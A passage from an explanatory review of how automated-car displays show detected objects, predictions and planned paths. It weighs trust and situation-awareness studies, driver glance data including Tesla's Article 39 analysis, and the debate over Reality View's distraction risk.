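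The number of predictions may matter as much as their quality. The mock-up placed circles above people walking along the sidewalk as well as people who might affect the car. Viewers had to remember what three colors meant, and many of the circles gave information they didn't need. The study can't separate the effects of number and quality, because no version showed a prediction only for the person the car was slowing down for.

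The low ratings don't prove that the predictions were harmful. Someone who sees a car misjudge pedestrians has good reason to think less of it, and the researchers interpret the other groups' higher ratings as a sign of over-trust. But they measured only opinions and didn't test whether viewers who saw the predictions noticed more or less of what was happening on the street.

The medium may also have affected the results. An earlier virtual-reality study by some of the same researchers found that showing pedestrians' intentions on the windshield increased trust. Colley and colleagues contrast its average trust score of 5.33 with their own scores of around 3. However, they used a five-point scale in 2022, so the earlier score must come from a different scale, and the gap may mean little. Putting the circles on a center screen would avoid cluttering the driver's view of the street, but matching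 each circle to a person outside could take even more effort.

A small study found more support for showing predictions. In *I Drive — You Trust*, Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019) interviewed 8 people and then tested an explanation screen with 16. The screen was meant to explain something a driverless car had already done. Participants could select from nine elements, such as detected objects, their predicted movement, the car's route and the range of its sensors. The detected objects and their predicted movement were the most important elements for understanding the situation, and participants' situation awareness improved after they saw the explanation.

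The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wiegand and colleagues studied maneuvers that had no obvious cause, so their participants had a specific question that a predicted movement could answer. The Ulm video showed predictions continuously, whether or not anything needed explaining.

### Giving reasons when they matter

In a 2015 driving experiment, Koo and others tested messages about what a partly automated car was doing and why. As Wiegand and colleagues summarize it, people drove poorly when the messages described only the car's behavior. They preferred messages that gave the reason, and drove better with them. Messages that gave both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

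*Catch My Drift* (Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll, 2018) tested whether people understood what a self-driving car was doing and why. In a simulator at the Technical University of Munich, 32 people rode through a virtual city. Each person took four drives of about three minutes, with a full or basic windshield display, in clear weather or in fog that limited visibility to about 50 meters. Several times during each drive, the researchers paused the simulation, blacked out the picture and asked questions such as why the car had just slowed down or what it would do next.

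| Average score on the questions | Basic display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 50% | 70% |
| Fog | 39% | 65% |

The basic display showed only trip information, directions and the speed. The full display could also outline hazards in yellow or red, mark where the car would stop, point out oncoming traffic, explain who had the right of way and indicate how confident the system was. Most of these elements appeared only when they were relevant, so viewers had less to read at any moment than this list suggests. If a hazard became acute, other graphics disappeared so that people would look at it.

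The gain looks larger in fog, but Lindemann and colleagues didn't find that people's scores fell significantly less with the full display when visibility worsened. They also assumed a highly reliable car and scripted the hazards, so their display didn't miss objects the way a real detector can. Real fog also limits what a car's cameras can detect, so the display might fail when people need it most.

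The experiment also compared a great deal of information with very little, so it can't show which elements helped. The scoring may have slightly favored the full display because, on questions about threats, participants gained points for each real threat they identified but lost none for naming harmless objects.

Lindemann and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own awareness. With the basic display, people who felt more aware tended to score slightly higher on the questions. With the full display, the overall self-rating was not significantly related to the score. Self-ratings were therefore a poor measure of how well informed participants were, which matters for the Ulm study because it relied entirely on them. Participants in Munich also trusted the car more with the full display. In fog, their average trust rating rose from 4.1 to 5.4 out of 7, although the car was no more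 reliable.

Together, the experiments support a display that always shows what the car is about to do, gives a reason when the car does something unexpected, and shows a prediction only for a road user who affects the plan. For the woman at the crosswalk, the display might show a path that ends before the stripes and a highlight around her, with no circles above the people walking past the shops. Waymo's "yielding to pedestrians" message already works similarly.

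None of these experiments compared such a display with a fuller one while people supervised a partially automated car. Selection also carries a risk for a supervising driver, because the software may wrongly classify the woman as unimportant. The display would then leave out the prediction about her just when the driver needs to know about the error.

### Fitting the display to each user

The right amount of information may differ from person to person. Colley and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Currano and others that compared simple windshield graphics, complex ones and none at all. The effects depended on how much was happening on the road and on how participants described their own driving style. Currano and others concluded that the display should adapt to both.

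In *OptiCarVis*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm adapt the display on a simulated windshield. The display had seven elements, including markings on detected objects, pedestrians' predicted intentions, the paths of other vehicles and the car's planned path. Sixteen settings controlled which elements appeared and how large or transparent some of them were.

The user takes a 33-second simulated ride with one combination of settings, then rates mental effort, trust, predictability, perceived safety, acceptance and appearance. The algorithm uses these ratings to estimate how the user would rate combinations they haven't seen, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then selects the next combination to try. In the standard version, the first five rides sample different parts of the range, and the algorithm chooses settings for the next ten based on the ratings so far. The algorithm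 stops early if the user gives a perfect rating on every scale.

Often no combination is best on every scale. An invented example has only two scales, perceived safety and low mental effort, each running from −1 to 1. Design A scores 0.6 for safety and −0.2 for low effort. Design B scores 0.1 and 0.5. Neither design is better on both scales, so the algorithm keeps A and B.

The algorithm measures progress as an area on a chart of the two scales. The area covers every pair of scores that at least one design has matched or beaten. Measured from the corner with the worst possible scores, designs A and B together cover an area of 2.05. A new design that scored 0.5 and 0.4 would increase this to 2.29. A new design's scores aren't known in advance, so the algorithm chooses the design with the largest expected increase. With six scales, it uses a six-dimensional volume in the same way.

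Jansen and colleagues tested this online with 117 people. Some saw no graphics, some saw a design based on the settings of eight experts, and some made their own design with sliders. The others used one of three versions of the algorithm with different starting points. People who used the algorithm gave higher ratings for trust, usefulness and satisfaction than people who saw the expert design or made their own. They also felt safer than people who made their own design, and found the car more predictable than people who saw the expert design did. Their mental effort did not increase.

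The comparison with experts is weaker than it sounds because the researchers averaged the eight experts' settings. If four experts prefer a large, faint path and four prefer a small, solid one, the average is a medium-sized, partly transparent path that none of them chose.

### Three days with the same display

In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit lasts beyond a first session. They recruited 74 people in the United States for three days. On the first day, participants got a display in one of the same six ways. The researchers then randomly assigned those who had graphics either to keep the same display or to have the algorithm adjust it once a day based on the previous day's ratings.

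Averaged over the three days, people whose displays kept changing rated usefulness at 6.29 out of 7, compared with 4.93 among people whose displays stayed the same. Between the first day and the third, mental effort in the group with changing displays fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20, and trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5. In the group with unchanged displays, ratings of usefulness and appearance declined.

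Two adjustments made a surprisingly large difference. Most of the drop in mental effort came between the first and second days, and the researchers attribute part of the benefit to novelty and repeated exposure. People may also have liked any change to the display, or grown bored with one that stayed the same. A third group with random adjustments would have helped separate these explanations. The samples were also small, with about seven people for each combination of starting design and group.

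Frequent adjustments might also be unwelcome in a real car, because a driver who has learned where to look and what each line means would have to keep relearning the display. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest that safety or legal requirements might call for one consistent design.

The algorithm's goal is a more serious problem, because both studies count higher trust as an improvement regardless of how well the car drives. This contradicts the transparency model, in which a good display of an unreliable system should lower trust. Both papers also cite the 2022 Ulm study as evidence that showing the planned path raises trust, although that study found that it lowered it. If a user reacted as the Ulm viewers did, the algorithm would tend to hide the path, even if the lower trust was justified.

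Designers could instead optimize the algorithm for correct answers to questions like those in the Munich simulator. Neither study measured what participants noticed, so neither shows whether the displays they liked best also kept them best informed. Both simulated a Level 4 car, whose passengers would lose little if the planned path disappeared from the screen. But a driver supervising partial automation could lose an early sign that the car was about to turn the wrong way.

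## Does showing the planned path help?

A driver supervising an automated car can most easily stop a wrong turn before it begins. A preview of the planned path may give the driver a second or two to intervene.

The simplest preview is a ribbon on the road ahead of the car on the display, which bends where the planned path turns. If the ribbon always covers the same number of seconds, it also gets shorter when the planned speed drops. An arrow into the next lane shows a planned lane change. A ghost car, a pale copy of the driver's car, can mark where the car will end up in that lane. For parking, the display can mark the chosen space. Tesla's Reality View has both arrows and parking marks.

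A ghost car helps the driver check whether a gap is big enough, at least between vehicles the software has detected. But neither a ghost car nor an arrow shows when the car will move. A countdown does, but another element is needed to show where the car will go.

### Time to object

Say an arrow appears 3 seconds before the car starts to change lanes. The driver takes 1 second to notice it and 1.5 seconds to check the mirrors and judge whether the lane is clear. The time left to act is:

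3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 seconds

That may be just enough time to press the brake pedal and cancel the maneuver. With a 2-second preview, the car would start changing lanes half a second before the driver had decided. The driver could still intervene, since a lane change takes several seconds, but might have to steer back instead of keeping the car in its lane.

A new object may take up to 444 milliseconds to appear in Reality View. If the arrows in Reality View are equally late, the delay uses up nearly all of the half second.

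How quickly the driver notices the arrow depends on where they are looking. A driver who watches the road and glances at the screen once every 4 seconds has a one-in-four chance of seeing a new arrow within the first second. A sound would alert them sooner. Showing the arrow earlier would also help, but traffic would have more time to change before the car acts, so the car would be more likely to abandon the plan.

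### Does the path raise trust?

Two online experiments from Ulm University had opposite results. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) showed 238 people in the United States a nearly seven-minute video of a real drive through a quiet town. Each person saw one of four versions, with the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. The paths were lines that changed from blue near the vehicle to red farther away, where the software was less certain.

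The other experiment is the 2022 study by Colley and colleagues, with its eight versions of a drive through the busy center of Ulm.

| Average rating | Own path hidden | Own path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, 2022 (1–5) | 3.54 | 3.11 |
| Trust, 2023 (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.71 |
| Clear what the car will do next, 2023 (1–7) | 4.90 | 5.10 |

In a 2022 experiment, showing the planned path had no significant effect on how clear the car's next action was, and it lowered people's ratings of how well the car predicted what pedestrians and other vehicles would do. The effect on trust reversed between the experiments, but the streets, drawing styles and other graphics all differed, so it isn't possible to tell which difference caused the reversal. Showing a planned path doesn't reliably raise trust, and both results come from people imagining a ride as passengers.

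The researchers drove the car in the 2023 video by hand so that its computers could record the sensor data more reliably, and they calculated the planned path afterward. The line showed what the planner would have done, which may have differed slightly from what the driver did. The researchers think the differences were small, and no viewer mentioned any.

The graphics also affected how people judged the driving, although the same person had driven the same route in every version. Viewers who saw other vehicles' predicted paths rated the steering at 5.93 out of 7, compared with 5.51 among those who didn't. They also rated the braking and acceleration higher. In the 2022 study, predictions had lowered the steering ratings, so graphics can apparently make identical driving look better or worse.

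Colley and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived safety between the versions, although they write in their abstract that the other vehicles' paths made people feel safer. Their advice on how to draw uncertainty is also open to doubt. In a first experiment, 280 people watched a simulated city ride with one of 12 path designs or none. The designs used a line, a double line or a cone, with or without color and fading. No design differed significantly from the video without a path. One viewer thought the double lines looked like headlights. The researchers chose a colored line partly because earlier work had favored color, and dropped fading because it made the car's behavior harder to understand.

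### Do other vehicles' paths add mental load?

In their 2026 study of displays used over three days, Colley and colleagues summarize the 2022 experiment as showing that the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. The experiment does not establish this, because every version that showed the vehicles' arrows also showed circles above pedestrians and cyclists, and the circles could have caused the entire increase.

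In the 2023 experiment, showing vehicles' paths without circles had no significant effect on mental effort, even though the software also predicted paths for parked cars, which might pull out. To avoid clutter, the researchers drew only the most likely path for each vehicle.

The evidence doesn't show that vehicle paths add mental load, but it doesn't rule that out. The town was quiet, and viewers only had to watch and then answer one question about effort. A driver who also has to check the mirrors might find the same paths more demanding.

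Showing other vehicles' paths may partly substitute for showing the car's own. In the 2023 experiment, people found the car's next action about equally clear whether they saw its own path, the other vehicles' paths or both, and much less clear only when they saw neither. If the display shows that an oncoming car will cross the junction, a viewer can guess that their own car will wait.

### Announcing a maneuver

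A ribbon is always on the screen, so a driver has to notice when it changes. Other experiments tested messages that appear only when the car is about to do something.

Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Designing user interfaces for partially automated Vehicles*, tested such messages in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The 22 drivers kept their hands on the wheel and supervised a Level 2 car at 100 km/h. Vehicles merged in front of it from on-ramps, leaving a gap of 5 or 25 meters, and the car either braked or moved to the left lane. Each driver tried four interfaces and a condition with no interface. All four interfaces showed the surrounding traffic from above and gave a message when the system detected a merging vehicle. Two of them also announced what the car was about to do. One interface with this announcement and one without it also used sound and speech.

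Drivers ranked the version with both the announcement and sound highest for trust and acceptance, and felt the least risk with it. They still didn't feel entirely safe in the most critical events.

Spoken announcements take time, however. The car played an attention sound for 1.24 seconds, then said "merging vehicle detected" (1.4 seconds) and "we are changing lane" (1.1 seconds). Played one after another, these take about 3.7 seconds, longer than the whole preview in the example above. The driver can start looking around at the first sound, but doesn't learn what the car will do until the last phrase. A short tone and an arrow would convey the plan sooner, and the arrow would also show the direction.

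The picture covered only 60 meters ahead and 10 meters behind, which is enough to show a merging vehicle but not to check that a lane change is safe. A car in the left lane traveling at 120 km/h gains about 17 meters in 3 seconds on one traveling at 100 km/h. If the faster car were going to draw level just as the lane change began, it would still be outside the picture when a 3-second preview started, and the driver would have to find it in the mirror.

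Sound also helped people who weren't watching the road. In *How manoeuvre information via auditory (spatial and beep) and visual UI* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2024), 27 drivers typed on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car overtook, slowed for a traffic jam, took an exit and passed through a roundabout. The car announced these maneuvers with text and images alone, with a beep added, or with added sounds that moved around the cabin. When the car overtook, for example, a sound moved from the front right speaker to the rear as the slower vehicle fell behind.

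All three versions increased trust, acceptance, situation awareness and the sense of control, without significantly changing overall mental load. The benefits were greater with sound, but the moving sounds differed only marginally from the beep. A single beep may be enough to make a driver look at the screen, which can then show the maneuver.

A sound can't show whether the maneuver is safe, though. In a 2021 study by Basantis and others, which Kim and colleagues summarize, rear-seat passengers felt comfortable and safe when sounds announced the car's maneuvers. But the sounds did little to direct their attention to details of the surroundings, which a supervising driver needs to decide whether to object.

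### Previews in a moving vehicle

Oliveira, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of system transparency on trust*, tested four interfaces with 25 people riding in a pod that actually drove itself, at low speed, around an indoor arena. The simplest interface only tracked the journey. The most elaborate covered the windshield with graphics that highlighted hazards and showed the pod's intended path.

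People clearly preferred the windshield graphics and an animated picture of the surroundings. Their trust was significantly higher with these interfaces than before the trial, but by then they had also ridden safely in the pod, which could have raised their trust with any interface. Some weren't sure they wanted the information all the time, and some felt motion sick when the pod showed the more engaging content. People watching a video at home don't have that problem, so online experiments may make moving graphics seem more comfortable than they are.

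### Which facts help a driver judge a lane change?

A preview could also show the facts behind a maneuver. In *Investigating drivers’ trust in autonomous vehicles’ decisions of lane changing events*, Ayoub and Zhou tested this in an online survey at the University of Michigan-Dearborn. They surveyed 250 people and analyzed responses from 190. The survey, from about 2020, used still images, so it didn't test how quickly people could respond.

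Each person judged 20 lane changes on a six-lane highway, once from tables of numbers and once from pictures. Separate groups saw between three and seven facts about each lane change. The lane changes came from software that had learned to predict them from recorded traffic.

Pictures took less mental effort than tables. With five facts, people rated the effort at 3.42 out of 7 for pictures and 4.22 for tables. More facts didn't steadily increase trust. For pictures, trust was 4.74 with three facts, 3.97 with five and 4.64 with seven, while the perceived risk of the maneuver rose from 3.68 with three facts to 5.00 with seven. People tended to prefer four to six facts.

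The choice of facts may matter more than the number, because the facts that best predict a lane change aren't necessarily the ones a driver needs to decide whether to stop it. In one example, the car was about to move left. The four-fact version showed the distances to the vehicles ahead in the car's own lane and the left lane, which lane the car was in, and the speed of a vehicle behind in the right lane. Only the five-fact version included the vehicle behind in the left lane, about 129 meters back, which could hit the car as it moved over.

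### A smooth path through an obstacle

Even a well-designed preview can show only the car's planned path. If the software misses a mattress lying on the highway, the screen shows an empty lane with the ribbon running straight ahead, as it would on a clear road, so a driver who looks only at the screen sees nothing wrong.

The ribbon showing the planned path is more useful to a driver who has already seen the mattress through the windshield. If the ribbon normally bends around obstacles or stops short of them, a straight ribbon suggests that the car has no plan to avoid the mattress. The driver should then brake, whether the software missed the mattress or detected it and ignored it. Drawn objects can't give this warning, because an object on the screen may have no effect on the plan. The ribbon works this way even in an end-to-end car, as long as it shows the path that the driving network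 itself produces.

The driver needs to know how early the planned-path ribbon usually changes. If the car tends to brake late, the ribbon may stay straight for several seconds before the car responds as it normally does. The ribbon's shape and length also have to represent the plan. In the 2023 study's simulated ride, the length of each path depended only on the car's current speed, so it wouldn't have shortened until the car was already slowing down.

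A path drawn on the windshield makes the comparison easier because the driver sees it run through the real mattress. With a center screen, the driver has to remember where the mattress was and look for the same place in the drawing.

### When the preview is wrong or keeps changing

The two Delft experiments included no automation failures, so they do not show whether a preview helps people stop a dangerous maneuver. Kim and colleagues expected drivers to brake less often when the Level 2 car gave them more information, but less braking is a benefit only if the car's plan is safe. In a better test, the car would sometimes announce a lane change into an occupied lane, and researchers would count how many drivers stopped it in time.

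The Ulm videos come closer because both contained real prediction errors. But the researchers drew the car's own path by hand in the 2022 video, so a planner's revisions can't have caused the lower trust in versions that showed that path.

In 2023, a neural network predicted where other vehicles in a video would be over the next three seconds. On a benchmark of recorded traffic, its predictions were off by an average of 4.19 meters after three seconds, and 63 percent ended more than two meters from the vehicle's true position. The benchmark is weighted toward difficult cases such as turns, so the errors in the video may have been smaller. Viewers who saw the predictions rated the car's ability to predict other vehicles' movements about the same as viewers who didn't.

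They may not have noticed the errors. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 42 meters in three seconds, so a line that is 4 meters too long looks nearly right. A 4-meter error to the side would put the vehicle in another lane, so the direction of an error matters as much as its size to a driver checking a plan.

A preview can also change too often to be readable. For example, if the planner keeps switching between waiting behind a stopped van and going around it, the displayed path jumps between the two. The driver can see that the plan keeps changing, but neither path stays on the screen long enough to check.

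Even if each update rarely changes the plan, the plan may change before the driver has finished judging it. A planner that updates ten times a second makes 15 new plans in the 1.5 seconds the driver needs to judge one. If each update has a 5 percent chance of visibly changing the plan, independently of the others, the chance that the plan stays the same throughout is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent.

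The display could wait until a plan had stayed the same for half a second before drawing it. In the lane-change example, that would use up all the time the driver had left to act. The display could instead draw a doubtful plan more faintly. Colley and colleagues describe a 2021 study of explanations for passengers in which Schneider and others reduced the color of the planned path in an unclear situation.

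A car can delay an optional maneuver. Before passing a slow truck, for example, it can show the arrow, hold its lane for 3 seconds, and move only if the plan is still good. It can't wait when another vehicle cuts in. In some events in the Level 2 simulator, the car braked at 8 m/s², which slows a car from 100 to 60 km/h in 1.4 seconds, the time it takes to say "merging vehicle detected."

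## How often do drivers look at the screen, and what does it cost?

A preview of the planned path helps drivers only if they look at it, which means looking away from the road. Researchers have measured how long people look at screens in partially automated cars, but rarely how long they look at the rendering of the car's surroundings. They also disagree about whether looking at the screen is a distraction or part of supervising the car.

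### How researchers measure a glance

A glance lasts from the moment the eyes reach an area until they leave it. It can contain several fixations, which are brief pauses on one spot.

In simulators, participants often wear eye-tracking glasses. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) used a pair that recorded gaze 50 times a second. In road studies, a camera often films the driver's face instead. People then label each glance in the video "road," "mirror" or "center screen," or software estimates the area from the driver's eyes and head. Many road studies are naturalistic, meaning they record everyday driving instead of setting people tasks. One example is *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019), which was funded by a Toyota safety research center. Naturalistic recordings are messier than laboratory data, and *A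 Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* (Morando) describes a method for cleaning them up before measuring glances.

The center screen often shows the environment rendering next to a map and the music controls, and few eye trackers can reliably tell which of these a driver is looking at in a moving car. If a tracker is off by 3 degrees and the screen is 75 centimeters from the driver's eyes, the estimated point is about 4 centimeters from the true one. The tracker could then record a look at the rendering as a look at the map. The error is also far too large to show whether the driver looked at a cyclist in the rendering or at the lane line beside it. *From Laboratory to Road* (2026) reports that a calibration correction calculated from indoor recordings substantially reduced the error of wearable trackers in a pilot test in 41 road scenes.

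Researchers also discard detail on purpose. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* started with ten areas, four of them on a tablet used as the car's screen. The researchers merged the areas to simplify the data, because they mainly wanted to compare the windshield with the tablet.

Even a perfect eye tracker wouldn't show why a driver looked at the on-screen picture of the road. The driver may be checking whether the car has detected a cyclist, or just enjoying the graphics.

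### Glances in everyday driving

The best-known figures come from *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021). The researchers compared drivers' glances before and after 290 occasions when they switched off Autopilot on the highway by choice, not in an emergency. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time, and fewer of those looks were related to driving. They looked most often and for longest downward or at the center of the dashboard, and 22 percent of these glances lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4 percent in manual driving, according to ScienceAlert's report on the study. Drivers didn't make up for the extra time by looking at the road for longer between glances.

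Morando and colleagues classed looks downward and at the center of the dashboard as unrelated to driving. This category doesn't separate looks at the map, the music or a phone in the driver's lap. It probably contains few looks at Tesla's drawing of the road, because data collection began in 2016, when the only Teslas on sale were the Model S and Model X, which showed that drawing on the instrument cluster. A Model 3 has no instrument cluster, so its driver has to look at the center screen even to check whether the automation is on. Applying the same labels to a Model 3 would count some supervision of the automation as unrelated to driving.

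Some of the difference may also come from the road and traffic ahead. A driver may switch off Autopilot because an exit or heavy traffic is coming up, and would then watch the road more closely in any car.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* examined what happens when drivers switch Autopilot on. In data from 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways, looks downward and at the center of the dashboard rose above 18 percent immediately afterward, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. The speed of the change suggests that it didn't take a long, boring drive to make these owners look elsewhere, and they may have been waiting for Autopilot so that they could do something else.

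*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) matched drivers' glances at the center screen in production cars with their touches on that screen. The average glance was 0.45 seconds longer when the car was steering and controlling its speed than in manual driving, and glances of more than two seconds were about 3.6 times as likely. These drivers were operating the screen, so the result shows that they gave themselves more time to do so when the automation was on. The result doesn't show how long drivers look at the rendering, which requires no touching.

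Some glances at a display are clearly part of supervising. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied 14 drivers using Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free partial automation. Across the 265 times the system switched itself off, glances at the instrument cluster rose from 8 to 27 percent and glances at the road fell from 83 to 68 percent. The drivers had good reason to check what the car was doing, but they looked away from the road just as they became responsible for steering.

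Poor design can cause more of this checking. In *Eyes Off the Road*, a 2026 simulator study with 36 drivers, Ekambaram Thondaiman, Omidokun and colleagues kept the automation's abilities the same but changed how its functions were grouped and how the car communicated their status. Drivers who had to switch on each function separately spent significantly more time checking the status on a head-up display. Drivers' gaze was steadier and more focused on the road when a single control covered the speed functions and steering stayed separate. Looking at a status display for longer can therefore be a sign of uncertainty and doesn't necessarily mean that a driver is supervising the automation better.

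### Do people keep looking?

A driver who studies the display in the first week may ignore it a month later. Ulahannan, Jennings and colleagues looked for this kind of change over five consecutive days in a driving simulator (*Designing an Adaptive Interface*, 2020). Jaguar Land Rover sponsored the study. Seventeen people completed nine simulated commutes of 13 minutes each, one on the first day and two on each of the others. The car drove itself and nothing went wrong. An iPad showed nine icons, and participants wore eye-tracking glasses.

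Drivers spent 2.87 percent of the time looking at the iPad on the first day (about 22 seconds per drive) and 1.75 percent on the last (about 14 seconds). This change wasn't statistically significant, but there was a clearer change in what they looked at. The figures in the table are the researchers' daily totals divided by the number of drives.

| Icon | Fixations per drive, early in the week | Fixations per drive, day 5 |
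|---|---|---|
| Hazard scanner: hazards and the car's path ahead | 8.2 (day 2) | 1.5 |
| Action explanation: text saying what the car is doing and why | 13.8 (day 1) | 5.9 |
| Automation indicator | 1.1 (day 1) | 3.2 |

The hazard scanner was the icon most like an environment rendering. A fixation on any icon lasted about a third of a second, so by the last day participants looked at the hazard scanner for roughly one second in 26 minutes of driving. At that rate, a driver would almost never see a cyclist flicker on the screen.

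The participants may have had little reason to keep looking, since the simulated commute was uneventful and no one could get hurt. A large, moving picture of the street might also hold people's interest better than an icon. The researchers assumed that people were thinking about whatever they were looking at, which isn't always true.

Contrary to the usual worry about distraction, Ulahannan and colleagues suggest that drivers may need to look at the display more than their participants did, because the information on it affects how safely people use the automation. They add that nobody has agreed on how long a supervising driver should spend looking at the display.

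### When Tesla counts the screen as a safety check

Recent gaze data for Full Self-Driving (FSD) come from Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence that the company compiled to win European approval for the system. Tesla analyzed 28,307 lane changes by its engineering cars in Europe, 16,013 with FSD and 12,294 with a person driving. Ten times a second, a neural network estimated where the driver was looking, based on eyes, head position and other cues from the cabin camera. A lane change passed if the driver looked at a side mirror, a side window, the rearview mirror or the screen at least once in the five seconds before the car reached the lane line.

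| Lane changes with at least one such look | Manual driving | FSD |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| To the right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

Tesla calls this strong evidence against overreliance and complacency. However, a driver who looked only at the screen passed, even if they were choosing a song. Morando and colleagues would have counted the same look as unrelated to driving, so the two analyses could lead to opposite conclusions about the same behavior.

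The five-second window may also favor FSD. People who change lanes themselves can check the mirror before they decide, possibly more than five seconds before the car reaches the line. When FSD initiates the lane change, the driver checks in response, so the look is more likely to fall inside the window. These drivers were also trained staff, although Tesla reports consistent results from demonstration drives with people who weren't.

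According to the same document, when the monitoring system judges that a driver is inattentive, its warnings escalate to an instruction to take over immediately, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop. Tesla examined 513 million lane changes that FSD made for North American customers between October and December 2025. In 0.6 percent of them, or about 3 million, the system had asked the driver to watch the road in the seven seconds before the lane change. Tesla takes the low percentage as a sign of attentive drivers, but the figure includes only what the system treats as inattention. If the system allows longer looks at the center screen than at a phone, the figure may miss drivers who are absorbed in the visualization. Tesla's lane-change analysis gives no time limit for looks at the screen.

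Tesla has also asked European regulators to let FSD start a maneuver regardless of what the driver monitoring system has detected, even if a warning is showing. If they agree, a driver could be looking at the screen when the car begins to change lanes.

No road study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate looks at the environment rendering, in Teslas or in any other car.

### What two seconds can cost

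At 65 mph, a car travels 29 meters per second, so it covers about 58 meters during a two-second glance. The extra 0.45 seconds that drivers took with the automation on adds 13 meters.

The distance matters if something goes wrong during the glance. Suppose a Tesla is following another car at 65 mph with a gap of 58 meters. The car ahead brakes hard to a stop, and the automation doesn't respond. If both cars can brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the Tesla's speed multiplied by the time before its driver brakes:

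distance lost = 29 meters per second × delay

A driver who is watching the road and brakes after one second travels 29 meters before braking and stops with 29 meters to spare. If the driver looks down just as the car ahead brakes and looks up two seconds later, the delay is three seconds, so the Tesla travels 87 meters before braking and hits the other car.

Usually the automation would have braked, and the glance would have done no harm. That makes the risk hard to learn from experience, because a driver can look down hundreds of times without consequence. The risk also depends on when the driver looks down. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* reports that drivers adjust their glances to speed and to curves in the road, so a glance is probably less dangerous than it would be if drivers looked down at random.

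### When is a check worth the time?

A look at the screen can also give the driver more time to react, if the screen shows a problem before the driver could notice it on the road. For example, the planned path may bend toward the wrong lane three seconds before the car moves that way.

A rough calculation can compare the gain from looking at the screen with the loss. Suppose a driver looks at the screen at regular intervals, for *g* seconds each time, and the automation makes dangerous errors at random times. Many errors leave no sign on the screen, or one that the driver misreads. For the remaining share *p*, the sign is on the screen for *w* seconds before a driver watching the road would notice anything wrong, and the driver understands it by the end of the look.

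Errors that become visible on the road during a look cost the driver *g*/2 seconds on average. Longer looks make this more likely as well as more costly, so the expected loss grows with *g*². A look gains time only if it ends before the problem is visible on the road, so the expected gain grows with (*w* − *g*)². How often the driver looks affects both sides equally and cancels out. The checks are worth making if:

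*p* × (*w* − *g*)² > *g*²

| Share of errors that a check can reveal (*p*) | Warning needed for a 1-second look | Warning needed for a 2-second look |
|---|---|---|
| All | More than 2 s | More than 4 s |
| One in four | More than 3 s | More than 6 s |
| One in nine | More than 4 s | More than 8 s |

With three seconds of warning, one-second looks are worthwhile if they can reveal more than a quarter of dangerous errors. Two-second looks aren't worthwhile even if they can reveal every error. The calculation treats a second gained as equal to a second lost. It leaves out what drivers can notice from the corner of their eye and anything they might learn about the system for later trips.

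The rate for real drivers may be well below one in four when the error is a missed object, since most people in the E-Class experiment struggled to recognize that the car hadn't detected a vehicle. A wrong turn in the planned path is probably easier to recognize, because drivers can compare the path with where they want to go.

A driver can also make a glance at the screen more likely to help by having a specific reason to look. For example, someone who has already seen a mattress on the road far ahead needs only a quick look at the planned path. If the mattress is close, the driver should brake without checking the screen.

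### The argument over Reality View

On November 24, 2026, two days after Tesla released Reality View, DaSilva complained that the company wants drivers to watch the feature instead of concentrating on driving. A day earlier, 座舱笔记 (2026) had considered the same worry and rejected it in *开车盯着GTA风格的车机，会不会更容易分心出事故？* ("Will Watching a GTA-Style Car Screen Make Drivers More Distracted and Crash-Prone?"). According to its disclaimer, AI generated this Chinese article from public information.

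座舱笔记 concedes that realistic windows, clouds and lighting may tempt people to look more often than gray blocks did. But the article argues that the new picture is easier to read, because the arrow and path line appear on a realistic street and the driver doesn't have to work out what a symbol means.

The complaint is mainly about how much drivers look at the screen, and the reply is about how long each look lasts, so both could be right. For example, if drivers looked at the old display twice a minute for 1.2 seconds each time, and now look at Reality View four times a minute for 0.8 seconds, their total time looking at the screen rises from 2.4 to 3.2 seconds per minute. Yet the expected delay in noticing an error on the road falls by about a tenth, because longer looks add disproportionately to the delay. If each look still lasted 1.2 seconds, looking four times a minute would double the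 delay.

These numbers are invented, and neither side offers real ones. Longer glances with Autopilot on are weak support for the complaint, because they show how drivers use a screen while the car is steering, regardless of what it displays. The reply has even less support. A familiar-looking street may be quicker to understand than a diagram, but it also contains trees, shadows and buildings that the driver has to look past to find the arrow.

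座舱笔记 also points out that drivers can choose a simpler display, and mentions a "quiet mode" that reduces visual distraction. Nedelea describes a quieter cabin mode in the same sentence as a turn signal whose sound fades after a few clicks, so that mode may have more to do with noise. Drivers can certainly replace the scene with the map, but that removes the picture that is supposed to help them supervise. deCourville suggests also using Reality View to find a parking space while driving manually, but then no automation is steering the car while the driver looks at the screen.

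Tesla owners can choose between the scene and the map, so researchers could run a fair test by randomly assigning them to one or the other for several weeks and comparing the number and length of their looks at the center screen. The cabin camera would only need to detect looks at the screen, not which part drivers looked at, because any consistent difference between the groups would come from what the screen displayed. The test would have to run long enough for the novelty to wear off. Researchers would also need to stage some errors on a closed track to find out whether drivers who looked at the scene intervened sooner or later than those who had only the map.

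## Does seeing the system's errors help people notice its limits?

Suppose a driver looks at the screen at the right moment and sees the cyclist's figure flicker. According to the argument for raw displays, this driver will be better prepared than one who saw a steady figure. Four things have to happen:
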